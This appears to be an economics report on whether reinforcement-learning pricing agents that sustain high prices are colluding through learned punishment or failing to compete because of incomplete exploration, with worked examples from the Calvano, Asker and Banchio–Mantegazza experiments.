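# Telling collusion from failure to compete among learning pricing agents

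## High prices, collusion and the standard pricing experiment

Algorithmic pricing means letting software set and reset prices without a person deciding each one. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms were involved in pricing about a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon. Older pricing programs follow rules written by a person. Newer ones learn by trial and error, posting prices, recording the profits, and choosing the more profitable prices more often. When two or more of these learning programs compete in a simulated market, they often end up charging more than competing firms should, although nobody instructed them to and they exchange no messages. Researchers disagree about whether this is collusion, and much of the disagreement is about what keeps the prices high.

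One of the earliest experiments already showed how hard it is to tell collusion from failure to compete. *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2008) simulated firms that choose how much to produce. Each firm used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method explained below. The price was 40 minus total output, and each unit cost 4 to make. Two competing firms would produce 24 units in total, and two firms acting as a single monopolist would produce 18. The simulated pairs settled at about 20.

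That result alone might have indicated a cartel, but Waltman and Kaymak also simulated firms that had no memory of earlier periods, and firms that had a memory but valued only the current period's profit. A firm without memory cannot retaliate because it does not know what other firms did earlier, and a firm that ignores the future has no reason to worry about retaliation. The table gives average joint output at the end of the runs, from the version of the article reprinted in Waltman's thesis, *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality*. Full collusion would mean an output of 18 in every row.

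| Number of firms | Competitive output | No memory | Memory, only current profit counts | Memory, future profit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.0 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 27.0 | 21.5 | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 22.1 | 24.1 | 23.8 |
| 5 | 30.0 | 22.2 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| 6 | 30.9 | 22.6 | 24.7 | 21.9 |

Later writers have sometimes overstated Waltman and Kaymak's result. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which set the terms of the present debate, reports that output fell even further when the firms had neither memory nor foresight. That is true of memoryless firms in markets of four or five. In a market of two, far-sighted firms with a memory restricted output slightly more, and Waltman and Kaymak themselves thought the effect of memory was not very large. It is still puzzling that firms unable to take future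 punishment into account restricted output about as much as firms that could.

### What economists mean by collusion

Waltman and Kaymak called all of this collusion, since they applied the word to any conduct that brings joint profit above the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues similarly define algorithmic collusion by its outcome. Most economists who study cartels use a narrower definition. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives the usual version, in which firms collude when their strategies contain a reward-punishment scheme. Rivals keep their own prices high in future if a firm keeps to the high price, and price aggressively if it undercuts them. Harrington points out that firms could also obtain high prices without colluding, by lobbying the government for a price floor. He defines collusion by the causal link between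 a firm's current price and its rivals' future prices.

Such a scheme is like a contract that no court enforces, so its penalty must be severe enough to make undercutting unprofitable. The penalty must also be credible, meaning that it is in the firms' own interest to carry it out when it is called for. Harrington's simplest example is a trigger strategy. A firm starts at the high price and keeps charging it as long as every firm has always priced at or above it. After any undercutting, the firm charges the competitive price permanently. The punishment can also be short. In a stick-and-carrot strategy, firms charge low prices briefly (the stick) and then return to the high price (the carrot). If a firm shirks its part in the punishment, the punishment starts again.

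Calvano and colleagues adopted Harrington's definition and drew a distinction that other researchers have argued over. High prices may persist because each firm has correctly learned that a price cut would bring retaliation and lose money, or because the firms have failed to learn that a cut would make money. In a later note, *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues call the first case "genuine" collusion and the second "spurious". They classify the behavior of Waltman and Kaymak's firms as spurious collusion, and suspect that the firms stopped experimenting too soon to learn well. "Failure to compete" is a plainer name for the spurious case, since it is not collusion on the narrow definition.

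Failure to compete may last, and it harms buyers as much as a cartel charging the same prices. Calvano and colleagues argued in 2020 that it could hardly become a concern for competition authorities, because firms would soon discard an algorithm that grossly fails to optimise. This would require owners to see the profit they are missing. In Harrington's opening story, two managers each install a learning program they do not understand, watch profits rise, and keep it. Such a manager compares this year's profit with last year's, not with what a price cut the program never found would have earned, and if both programs are failing to compete, both firms earn more than they did under competition. The distinction between collusion and failure to compete still matters for choosing a remedy, because making retaliation harder does not lower prices that do not depend on retaliation.

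### The standard two-firm game

Most of the evidence comes from one simulated market, which Calvano and colleagues built and others have copied with small changes. Two firms sell similar but not identical products. In each period, both firms post their prices at the same time, and buyers respond. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), which replicates the market, lists its settings: each unit costs 1 to make, each product has a quality of 2, and a parameter of 0.25 controls how different the two products seem to buyers. The smaller this parameter, the more readily buyers switch to the cheaper firm.

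Demand follows the logit formula, a standard model of how buyers divide themselves among products. If firm 1 charges p₁ and firm 2 charges p₂, firm 1's share of the buyers is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

and its profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The final 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying neither product, so high prices drive some buyers out of the market altogether.

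The competitive benchmark is the static Nash price, about 1.473, at which neither firm could gain by changing its own price if only the current period counted. It is well above cost because the products differ, so each firm keeps some customers even when it charges more than the other. The second benchmark is the monopoly price, about 1.925, which maximises the firms' joint profit. By the formula, each firm at the Nash price sells to 47 per cent of buyers and earns 0.2229 per period, while 6 per cent of buyers go without. At the monopoly price, each firm sells to 36 per cent and earns 0.3375, and 27 per cent go without.

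The firms choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between about 1.43 and 1.97, a range that extends a little beyond both benchmarks. Neither benchmark falls exactly on this grid, which affects how to interpret small effects.

Researchers report their results on one of two scales, both of which run from 0 at the Nash benchmark to 1 at the monopoly benchmark:

Price index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

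Profit gain = (average profit − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229)

The price index and the profit gain are not interchangeable. Profit rises steeply just above the Nash price and hardly at all near the monopoly price, so if both firms price exactly halfway between the two, the price index is 0.50 but the profit gain is about 0.71. Calvano and colleagues report an average profit gain of 0.85 at their main settings, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report an average price index of 0.67 in their replication. These results are nearly the same, because two firms that both price at an index of 0.67 have a profit gain of about 0.86.

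The price grid alone can also raise profits. If both firms charge the nearest available price above the Nash price, their profit gain is about 0.12 without collusion or any real failure of learning, so only a larger gain counts as a finding.

### How a Q-learning agent arrives at a price

A pricing agent in this experiment has no information about demand, costs or its rival's aims. It uses a table of profit estimates. Each row represents a situation, or state, defined here by the pair of prices the two firms charged in the previous period. Each column represents a price the agent could charge next. Each firm has 15 possible prices, so the table has 225 rows, 15 columns and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds the agent's current estimate of how much profit it will earn, now and later, if it charges that price in that state and afterwards charges the prices it estimates to be best.

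Comparing present and future profit requires a discount factor, written δ. Calvano and colleagues set it at 0.95, so a profit one period away counts for 95 per cent of the same profit today, and one ten periods away counts for about 60 per cent.

In each period the agent looks up the row for last period's prices, picks a price, observes its profit, and sees which row it has landed in next. It then corrects the one cell it has just used:

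new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the next row)

The learning rate α, which is 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how much a single experience changes the estimate. All the other cells stay unchanged.

Such a table can come to reflect a threat of retaliation that nobody programmed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent's estimate for a certain price cut is 6.60. It tries the cut and earns 0.41. Because the cut changes last period's prices, the agent is now in a new row. The best estimate in that row is only 6.20, because on earlier visits the rival responded with low prices of its own. The experience is worth 0.41 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.30, so the estimate for the cut falls to about 6.56. If the rival had usually ignored such cuts, the new row might also be worth 6.60. The experience would then be worth 6.68, and the estimate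 would rise. Over many repetitions, the agent comes to avoid or favour the cut depending on what usually follows it.

The same arithmetic shows why collusion requires memory and foresight. When δ is 0, the term for the next row vanishes and the agent records only immediate profit. When the agent has no memory, the table shrinks to a single row, so its price cannot depend on what the rival did before. Collusion is impossible by design in both cases, so either kind of run can serve as a control, and any high prices in it must have another cause.

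An agent that always chose the price with the highest estimate would never correct its estimates of the others, so it has to explore by sometimes trying prices that currently look worse. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, the agent picks one of the 15 prices at random with probability e^(−βt) in period t, and otherwise takes the price with the highest estimate. At their main setting, with β at 0.000004, it chooses at random all the time at first, about 37 per cent of the time after 250,000 periods, and less than 2 per cent of the time after a million. Random choices alone take it to each cell of its table about 20 times on average. A session ends once neither agent's preferred price in any state has changed for 100,000 consecutive periods. This amount of exploration may or may not be enough, and too little can lead to high prices.

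Q-learning has been proven to find the best policy under certain conditions, but the proof assumes that the environment does not change. In a market with two learners, each agent is part of the other's environment, and both keep changing. There is no general guarantee that they will settle, or that what they settle on will be a good reply to the rival, so Calvano and colleagues could only check for both afterwards.

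### How much patience deterrence requires

Whether a threat can keep prices high depends on the profits at stake, which can be calculated for this market. If both firms charge the monopoly price of 1.925, each earns 0.3375 per period. A deviation is a departure from the settled price by one firm alone. The most profitable price cut for a single period is to about 1.66, at which the deviating firm sells to 62 per cent of buyers and earns 0.4117. The rival's profit falls to about 0.20, less than it would earn under competition.

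Now let the rival follow a trigger strategy and answer any cut by charging the Nash price for ever. The best the first firm can then do is to charge the Nash price too, which gives it 0.2229 in every later period. It compares two streams of profit. Staying at the monopoly price is worth 0.3375 in each period, or 0.3375/(1 − δ) in total. Cutting is worth 0.4117 once, followed by 0.2229 per period from the next period on. The firm prefers to stay if

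0.3375/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.4117 + δ × 0.2229/(1 − δ)

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229) = 0.0742 / 0.1888 ≈ 0.39

The numerator is the firm's gain in the period when it cuts its price, and the denominator is its profit in that period minus its profit while being punished. Calvano and colleagues also give a threshold of about 40 per cent for this strategy.

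The condition holds by a wide margin at the experiment's discount factor of δ = 0.95, where staying is worth 6.75 and cutting about 4.65. A much shorter punishment would also deter a cut. Suppose both firms charge the Nash price for one period after a cut and then return to the monopoly price. The firm that cut gains 0.0742 and, one period later, loses 0.3375 − 0.2229 = 0.1146, or about 0.109 after discounting. The cut is therefore unprofitable, as it would be for any δ above roughly 0.65. Neither firm would want to skip the punishment, since the Nash price is by definition the best reply to itself. An agent that remembers only the last pair of prices could follow this rule.

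Short punishments also suit learners better than permanent ones. Agents that experiment at random will eventually undercut each other by accident, and under a trigger strategy one accident would end the high prices permanently. Calvano and colleagues never observed trigger strategies. When they forced one agent to cut its price, they saw a brief price war followed by a gradual return to the earlier prices, which they likened to stick-and-carrot strategies.

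The threshold shows that a sufficiently patient firm could be deterred in this market, but it isn't evidence about what the agents have learned. It does imply that prices should fall to about the competitive level when δ is too low for deterrence, and Calvano and colleagues tested this prediction. At a δ of 0.35, just under the threshold, the average profit gain had dropped from over 0.80 to 0.16, and the grid alone could account for 0.12 of that. Agents without memory also had profit gains only slightly above what the grid would produce.

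These control runs are the main reason to think that Calvano and colleagues' agents were doing something different from Waltman and Kaymak's, but the evidence is imperfect. The profit gain began to fall well before δ reached the threshold, and as δ fell further still, the gain rose slightly instead of staying flat, as theory predicts it should. Calvano and colleagues suspect that changing δ also changes the effective speed of learning. If so, some of the decline in profit gain might reflect how the agents learn rather than whether they can be deterred.

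### Why the same price index fits both diagnoses

Two pairs of agents could both settle at a price of 1.78 but respond differently to price cuts. This price is the tenth on the grid, with a price index of about 0.67, and agents often settle there in the experiment of Calvano and colleagues. In one pair, each agent's table leads it to answer any cut with a price war long enough to make the cut unprofitable. In the other, each agent would keep charging 1.78 whatever its rival did. An agent in this second pair could lower its price to 1.62 and raise its profit from 0.322 to 0.354 in every period from then on, a gain of about a tenth, but it has not learned this. Both pairs charge the same prices and earn the same profits in every period, so averaging prices or profits over any number of periods cannot distinguish them.

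The reason is that an observer sees only a small part of each agent's strategy. A settled agent's strategy specifies a price for each of the 225 states, but two agents holding a constant pair of prices visit only one state. Any punishment for deviating would occur in the other 224, so it doesn't appear in the record as long as neither agent deviates. An effective threat of punishment makes the observer's task harder because it deters the deviations that would reveal it.

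At the learning rate used in the table above, Waltman and Kaymak's memoryless pairs earned an average joint profit of 314.7, in a market where competition yields 288 and full collusion 324. Their profit gain was therefore 0.74, within the range of 0.70 to 0.90 that Calvano and colleagues found for their own agents across all the learning settings they tried. The two measures are not quite the same, because firms choose quantities in the first market and prices in the second. Even so, agents that were incapable of punishing anyone scored about as high as agents said to collude.

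Recent work also studies language-model pricing agents, which have no table. In each period, a large language model receives a plain-language description of the market, an instruction to maximise profit and a record of recent prices, and it replies with a price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts the best-known early result, by Fish and colleagues, whose agents soon reached prices above the competitive level although their instructions did not mention coordination. With these agents too, the outcome may not reveal the strategy. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained copies of one small language model against different scripted rivals and then paired each trained agent with itself. Two of the resulting pairs had the same profit gain, 0.96, but the agents in one pair ignored a price cut and those in the other matched it in full.

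## Incomplete exploration as a source of high prices

A learning agent may keep charging a high price because it has tried a lower one too few times, or at the wrong moments. A Q-learning agent updates only the estimate for the price it has just charged. Once it stops charging a price, the estimate for that price does not change, even if the rival has changed its behaviour and the price would now earn far more. High prices can then last without any threat of retaliation.

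### A two-price example

The mechanism is easiest to see in a cut-down version of the standard market. Let each firm choose between only two prices, the monopoly price of 1.925 ("high") and the static Nash price of 1.473 ("low"). The agents have no memory and count only current profit, so each agent's table shrinks to two estimates, one per price. The demand formula gives these profits per period:

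| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Agent charges high | 0.338 | 0.118 |
| Agent charges low | 0.368 | 0.223 |

The low price earns more whatever the rival does, so two agents with accurate estimates would both choose it. Without a memory, neither agent can punish the other.

Suppose both agents currently charge the high price, and each has charged the low price only in periods when the other did too. Each agent then values the high price at 0.338 and the low price at 0.223. Those figures match what the agent earned, but cutting its price now would earn it 0.368, because its rival is charging the high price.

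The agent can discover this only by cutting. With the usual learning rate of 0.15, one cut raises the estimate for the low price to

0.85 × 0.223 + 0.15 × 0.368 = 0.245

This is still well below 0.338, so the agent goes back to the high price. The estimate reaches 0.263 after a second cut, 0.304 after five and 0.334 after nine. Only the tenth cut raises it enough, to 0.339, to put the low price ahead. All ten cuts earned more than the high price would have, yet the agent returned to the high price after each of the first nine. The cuts need not be consecutive, since the estimate does not change between them, but the rival has to be charging the high price each time. If the rival cuts at the same time, the agent earns 0.223 and its estimate falls again.

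Once one agent switches, the other earns 0.118 at the high price and abandons it after five periods. If neither agent explores further, both settle on the low price in under thirty periods.

Whether an agent ever makes ten such cuts depends on how fast its exploration fades. If the chance of a random choice is ε and fades at rate β, the agent can expect about ε/β more random choices, half of them at the low price. With β at 0.000004, as in the standard experiment, it would try the low price at random about 125,000 times over the whole run, so an agent with only two estimates to learn would almost certainly find the cut. With β at 0.01, it would make about 50 such tries, with fewer than ten remaining once ε has fallen below 20 per cent. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) attributes the high prices of its own simulated Q-learners to errors of this general kind, namely statistically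 inaccurate profit estimates in the table.

The example starts from a false estimate, which only particular histories produce. An agent that tries both prices while its rival chooses at random earns an average of 0.295 from the low price and 0.228 from the high one, so it ranks them correctly. The estimate becomes wrong when the agent's low prices coincide with its rival's. This can happen when two agents learn in step with each other (discussed in the next section) or when they explore non-randomly.

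### Optimistic starting values

Optimistic initialisation is a common way to explore without randomness. The programmer initially sets every estimate in the table far too high, and the agent always charges the price with the highest estimate. Each price it tries earns less than estimated, so that price's estimate falls and another price's estimate becomes the highest. The agent keeps trying prices in this way until its estimates match what it earns.

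Optimistic initialisation can fail in the two-price market. Suppose both agents start with an estimate of 0.5 for each price, which is more than either price can earn, and both begin with the high price. Because they start alike, they always move together. Each tries the low price six times, the last time in period 25, and earns 0.223 each time. By then the estimate for the low price has fallen to 0.327. The estimate for the high price is falling towards 0.338 but cannot go below it, so neither agent ever cuts its price again. In real experiments the starting values usually differ and agents don't move in perfect step, but the same weakness remains. Once the estimate for a price has fallen below what the agent is earning, nothing leads the agent to try that price again. Calvano and colleagues point out in their 2023 note that Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning warns against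 optimistic initialisation in changing environments. A market with a second learner is always a changing environment.

### Updating one estimate or all of them

An agent could avoid the trap if it also worked out what the prices it did not charge would have earned. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, compared agents that do this with agents that don't. They call learning synchronous when the agent uses these calculated profits to update its estimates for the other prices too, and asynchronous when it updates only the estimate for the price it charged.

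In the two-price example, a synchronous agent charging the high price observes that its rival did the same, calculates that a cut would have earned 0.368, and uses that figure to correct its estimate for the low price. After ten periods the low price has the higher estimate, although the agent has never cut its price.

*Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2021) describes the market in which Asker and colleagues made the comparison. Two firms sell identical products that cost 2 to make, buyers pay anything below 10, and the firms choose among 100 prices but cannot react to past ones. Competition should therefore push the price down to about 2. The synchronous agents reached that level fairly quickly, while the asynchronous agents settled well above it. Asker and colleagues report that asynchronous learning can produce prices close to the monopoly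 level when agents put no weight on future profit. These high prices cannot be collusion on the narrow definition.

Synchronous updating requires information that the standard agent lacks. To compute the profit from a price it did not charge, an agent has to know something about demand and about what its rival did, though it may not need to know much. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in the short article *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that building simple economic reasoning into asynchronous agents changes their prices significantly. According to Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, the reasoning was that demand falls as price rises, and it reduced the excess in prices substantially.

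Synchronous updating corrects agents' ignorance about price cuts, but they can still collude. Calvano and colleagues report that some genuine collusion emerged among Asker and colleagues' synchronous agents when the agents could react to past prices and gave enough weight to future profits. They find this notable because Asker and colleagues had designed the agents to expect competitive behaviour from their rivals, which should have made collusion harder to learn.

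### Random exploration against optimistic starts

These results raised a doubt about the standard experiment, whose agents also update one estimate at a time. If such agents reach near-monopoly prices where collusion is impossible, their high prices elsewhere might not be collusive either. Calvano and colleagues replied in 2021, and at more length in 2023, that Asker and colleagues' agents reached high prices because of how they explored. Those agents started with optimistic values, whereas the agents in the standard experiment started with neutral values and explored at random.

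To test this, Calvano and colleagues put both kinds of agent into the same market. Two firms sold identical products that cost 1 to make, and buyers would pay up to 2. The firms had 15 prices to choose from, and the competitive outcome was the lowest price above cost, about 1.07. The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times.

Without memory, the agents that explored at random almost always settled at a price of 1.07 and never more than one step above it. With 100 possible prices instead of 15, they settled almost exactly at cost. The agents that started with optimistic estimates settled at much higher prices. When Calvano and colleagues combined the two methods, giving more weight to random exploration brought prices closer to cost.

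They then gave the agents a memory of one period and varied the discount factor δ. Agents with optimistic starts charged high prices even when δ was close to zero and future punishment hardly mattered to them. Agents that explored at random priced competitively at low δ and raised their prices only as δ increased. At high δ, they earned more than 80 per cent of monopoly profit. When Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to cut its price, these patient agents retaliated. The optimistic agents did not, at least when they had no memory or cared little about the future. The note leaves open whether patient agents with optimistic starts would have retaliated.

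This is good evidence that one-at-a-time updating does not by itself prevent agents from finding a profitable price cut. It is weaker evidence about how much the patient agents explored. The only exploration rate in the note is a β of 0.0004, which produces about 2,500 random choices per agent. That is more than 160 tries of each price for a memoryless agent with 15 estimates, but less than one try per estimate for an agent with a one-period memory and 3,375 estimates. Exploration at this β also fades twenty times faster than at the fastest rate in Calvano and colleagues' 2020 experiment. If the runs with memory used the same β, those agents learned mostly by following their current estimates, and their retaliation is more surprising than the note suggests.

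### What control runs can establish

High prices in a control run, such as those of Asker and colleagues' asynchronous agents, must have a cause other than punishment. Competitive prices in a control run show that the agents can find a profitable price cut under that run's conditions, but they may still miss profitable cuts in the main experiment.

In their 2020 paper, Calvano and colleagues ran competitive controls, which removed the possibility of collusion by lowering δ to 0.35 or removing the agents' memory. The profit gain was small in both cases, though it rose slightly at still lower values of δ. Both changes also affect how the agents learn.

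Removing the memory shrinks the table to 15 cells. At the main settings, an agent without a memory then tries each cell more than 16,000 times through random choice alone, compared with about 20 times for an agent with a memory. The memoryless control therefore shows that an agent finds the competitive price after thousands of random tries per cell, but it gives little evidence of what an agent would learn after only about 20.

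Lowering δ keeps the table at its full size, so it is the better control for exploration, but it also changes the speed of learning. Calvano and colleagues measure the weight of new information roughly by α(1 − δ), which is 0.0075 when δ is 0.95, about 0.098 when δ is 0.35, and 0.15 when δ is 0. An agent that ignores the future gives new profits about twenty times the weight that a patient agent does, so its estimates swing more with each random choice by its rival. This is how Calvano and colleagues explain the slight upturn. An impatient agent also has an easier task, since it only has to learn what each price earns immediately.

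The two controls have different flaws, so they are stronger together than either is alone, but the best evidence against a failure of learning comes from the main runs. After each run, Calvano and colleagues held the rival's final policy fixed, calculated the true value of every price in every state, and compared the agent's choices with the best available. At the main settings, both agents played a best reply in about half of the runs. On average, an agent gave up only 0.2 per cent of the value it could have had at the prices where it settled.

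By comparison, each agent in the previous section's unresponsive pair, which settles at 1.78, gives up about 9 per cent. With an average loss of 0.2 per cent, at most about one agent in 45 can be making a mistake that large. Since prices in these runs were well above the static Nash price, a cut would have been profitable if the rival had not reacted. In most runs, then, the rival's policy must have included a response that made cutting unprofitable. This does not settle whether that response counts as a punishment.

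### Lock-in without punishment

Simulations can show that agents get stuck at high prices, but not the exact conditions under which this happens. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove a theorem about these conditions for any number of firms and any finite list of prices. Their agents have a memory of one period. Until a deadline, they explore by choosing prices at random, favouring those with higher estimated value. Afterwards they always charge the price with the highest estimated value, while still updating their estimates.

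Call the high price C, and let π be what each firm earns per period when all of them charge it. The market locks in at C for good if two conditions hold for every firm at the deadline:

1. C has the highest estimate, both in the state the market has just reached and in the state in which every firm charged C last period.
2. In the state in which every firm charged C, no other price has an estimate above π/(1 − δ), the value of earning π for ever.

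The second condition is needed because the estimate for C changes. As the firms keep charging C, the estimate moves towards π/(1 − δ), and the agent would switch if it fell below the estimate for another price. In the two-price example only current profit counts, so δ is 0 and the limit is 0.338. The false estimate of 0.223 for the low price satisfies the condition, but the true figure of 0.368 would not.

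Both conditions can hold even when a price cut would not lose money, because they depend only on the estimates in the table when exploration stops. After that, the agents never charge another price in that state, so they never correct their estimates for those prices.

Chica and colleagues also prove that agents can reach this position from a table containing only zeros. Their proof follows a single run of luck in which every firm happens to draw C in every period before the deadline. The estimate for C rises, and the estimates for all other prices stay at zero because no firm has tried them. With n identical firms and m alternatives to C, the probability of lock-in is at least

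∏ (over t = 1, …, T − 1) [1 / (1 + m·e^(−yₜ/τₜ))]ⁿ

Here T is the deadline, yₜ is a minimum for how much the estimate for C has risen by period t, and τₜ is the "temperature", with higher values making choices more random. Less exploration, faster learning and a more profitable C each raise this bound.

The bound is positive but can be tiny. In the first two periods yₜ is zero, so each firm draws C with probability 1/(m + 1). With two firms and 15 prices, these two periods alone make the bound at most 1 in 50,625. Chica and colleagues say that they prove lock-in is possible but do not estimate how often it happens. The same argument works for the competitive price whenever firms earn a profit at that price, so two identical pairs of agents could lock in at different prices purely because of what they happened to try.

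One possible result is a policy that Chica and colleagues call naive collusion, in which each firm charges C regardless of what happened in the previous period. Since no firm would punish a price cut, cutting would be profitable and the policy is not an equilibrium, unless C is a static Nash price. In this report's terms, naive collusion is a failure to compete, and Chica and colleagues accept the equivalent label "spurious" for the lock-in they derive from the table of zeros. Other tables that satisfy the same two conditions contain a full trigger strategy. Chica and colleagues warn that a test for retaliation can miss naive collusion.

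Chica and colleagues trace the problem of incomplete exploration to a 1974 result by the economist Michael Rothschild about a seller that has no rivals and does not know the demand for its product. Such a seller learns about a price only by charging it, and it may settle permanently on a price that is not the most profitable, even if it experiments optimally.

### Whether more exploration lowers prices

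If incomplete exploration fully explained high prices, more exploration should lower them, and several studies find that it does. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated agents that use batteries to buy, store and resell electricity and learn only from past prices and payoffs. The agents soon reached outcomes that looked collusive, which Abada and Lambin argue could be due to imperfect exploration. They also found that a regulator could improve the outcome by intervening during learning or by requiring the agents to learn separately.

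*Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) examines the argument in a prisoner's dilemma, a game like the two-price example in which each side does better by undercutting, but both do worse if both undercut than if neither does. Under some technical assumptions, the paper shows that agents without memory do not end up cooperating if they explore at a constant rate forever. If exploration fades too fast, the agents may never learn to compete. At some point cooperation has the higher estimate in both agents' tables, and because they experiment less and less, they keep choosing it and confirming that estimate.

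They then simulated a market in which firms chose quantities and remembered the previous period, so punishment was possible. The agents' exploration rate fell during learning to a final level of 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent. Agents that explored more cooperated less. Abada and colleagues recommend that researchers rule out insufficient exploration before asking whether agents are genuinely colluding.

The memoryless result is hard to dispute, and it agrees with what Calvano and colleagues found for their own memoryless agents. The simulations with memory are more ambiguous, because continued exploration can also break up genuine collusion. If two agents each choose at random 10 per cent of the time, at least one of them does so in 19 per cent of periods, or about once every five. Price wars in the standard experiment usually lasted five to seven periods, so agents with such a policy would hardly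 ever return to the high price before the next random choice. One would therefore expect less cooperation at a final exploration rate of 10 per cent whether the high prices came from collusion or from incomplete exploration.

The standard experiment instead varies how long agents explore, and exploration always dies away eventually. Under these conditions, Calvano and colleagues found no sign that more exploration brings prices down to the competitive level. Profit gains tended to be highest when exploration was extensive and the learning rate was low, though taking either too far reduced them. More exploration also made it more common for both agents to play a best reply.

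The same pattern appeared with three firms, where the table grows from 3,375 cells to around 50,000. With β unchanged, the agents tried each cell far less often, and the profit gain was 64 per cent. When Calvano and colleagues let the agents explore for longer, and lowered the learning rate to match, the gain rose to nearly 75 per cent. The gain should have fallen if prices had been high because the agents had tried price cuts too rarely.

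These findings are compatible if exploration has two effects. It reveals profitable price cuts, which lowers prices wherever rivals do not react to a cut. Where agents have a memory and value the future, it also lets them learn from experience to retaliate and to expect retaliation. Chica and colleagues make a similar point about their second condition. After long exploration, an agent may have a low estimate for a price cut because it has tried the cut many times and been punished, rather than because it has never tried it.

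The evidence is also mixed on whether better algorithms would solve the problem. Abada and colleagues tested actor-critic agents, which use one neural network to choose actions and another to evaluate them. In the market they studied, these agents did not cooperate and consistently earned more than opposing Q-learners. Abada and colleagues conclude that using a simple Q-learner is not individually rational for a firm, and that firms' choice of overly simple algorithms might itself be a sign of tacit collusion. But Calvano and colleagues cite work by Frick in which actor-critic agents learned genuine collusion much faster than Q-learners do.

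Firms would not necessarily choose enough exploration to restore competition. In Conjeaud's model, two owners each choose a constant exploration rate for a memoryless Q-learner and collect its long-run average profit. High rates can make the agents compete. An owner has some reason to choose a high rate, because an agent that explores more learns sooner that undercutting is profitable and can exploit a slower rival. In simulations, the owners chose more exploration than would maximise their joint profit. Yet Conjeaud proves that in every equilibrium both owners earn strictly more than under static Nash play. Since neither owner can gain in equilibrium by changing its own exploration rate, this result weakens Calvano and colleagues' argument that firms would soon discard algorithms that grossly fail to optimise.

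## Correlated learning and wrong demand estimates as sources of high prices

An agent can try a price cut many times and still underestimate how profitable it is. The profit depends on the rival's price in the same period, and when two agents learn at the same time, each may make most of its cuts while the other is also cutting. More trials don't correct the estimate while that pattern lasts. Agents that fit a demand curve to their sales can get the curve wrong for a similar reason. Either error can raise prices without any threat of retaliation.

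### Spontaneous coupling

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analyses pairs of Q-learning agents that have no memory and never stop exploring. They play a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent has two dollars and can keep them or pay them into a pool, which grows by a factor g before they share it equally. With g at 1.8, each agent earns 3.6 if both pay in and 2 if neither does. If only one pays in, it earns 1.8 and the other earns 3.8. Keeping the money ("defecting") earns an agent more whatever the other does, as the low price does in the two-price market of the previous section. Paying in ("cooperating") corresponds to the high price.

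In simulations with 10 per cent random choices, the agents defected when g was low. When g was high they mostly cooperated, with short, irregular spells of defection. A cycle runs as follows:

1. Both agents cooperate and value cooperation at nearly 3.6 per period. Now and then one defects at random and earns 3.8, so its estimate for defecting creeps up.
2. One agent's estimate for defecting overtakes its estimate for cooperating, and it starts to defect. The other now earns 1.8 from cooperating, lowers its estimate quickly, and defects as well.
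3. Both earn 2. The estimate for defecting falls fast, because the agents now update it in almost every period. The estimate for cooperating hardly moves, because they rarely cooperate.
4. Cooperation again has the higher estimate, and both agents return to it at nearly the same time.

Each agent observes only its own action and payoff. It estimates the payoff from cooperating using periods in which the other agent mostly cooperated, and after step 3 it estimates the payoff from defecting using periods in which the other agent defected. Its estimates are therefore about 3.6 for cooperating and closer to 2 for defecting, although defecting would earn 0.2 more whatever the other agent did. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the two agents' estimates spontaneous coupling.

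To analyse the cycle, they let the agents update very often in very small steps, which turns the jumps into smooth motion. The important place is the boundary where an agent's two estimates are equal. Let x be their common value per period. With g at 1.8 and 10 per cent exploration, the estimates change at these rates, leaving out the learning rate, which multiplies all four:

| | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
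|---|---|---|
| Both agents prefer to cooperate | 0.95 × (3.51 − x) | 0.05 × (3.71 − x) |
| Both agents prefer to defect | 0.05 × (1.89 − x) | 0.95 × (2.09 − x) |

The first factor is how often the agent takes the action and therefore updates the estimate. The first number in the brackets is the average payoff, allowing for the other agent's random choices. When x is just above 3.5, the estimate for defecting rises faster in the top row, which pushes the agents towards defection. In the bottom row it falls much faster, which pushes them back. The agents therefore stay on the boundary and slide along it until the movements cancel. This happens at an x of about 3.51, where both agents prefer to cooperate about 99 per cent of the time.

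Such a resting point exists only if the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

which is two-thirds when g is 1.8. With more exploration than that, the agents always end up defecting. With less, the outcome depends on their starting estimates. Applied to the two-price market, the same equations put the threshold at about 39 per cent. The proof assumes that both agents start with identical estimates. Without that assumption the motion is chaotic, but Banchio and Mantegazza's formula for the time spent cooperating still fits their simulations reasonably well.

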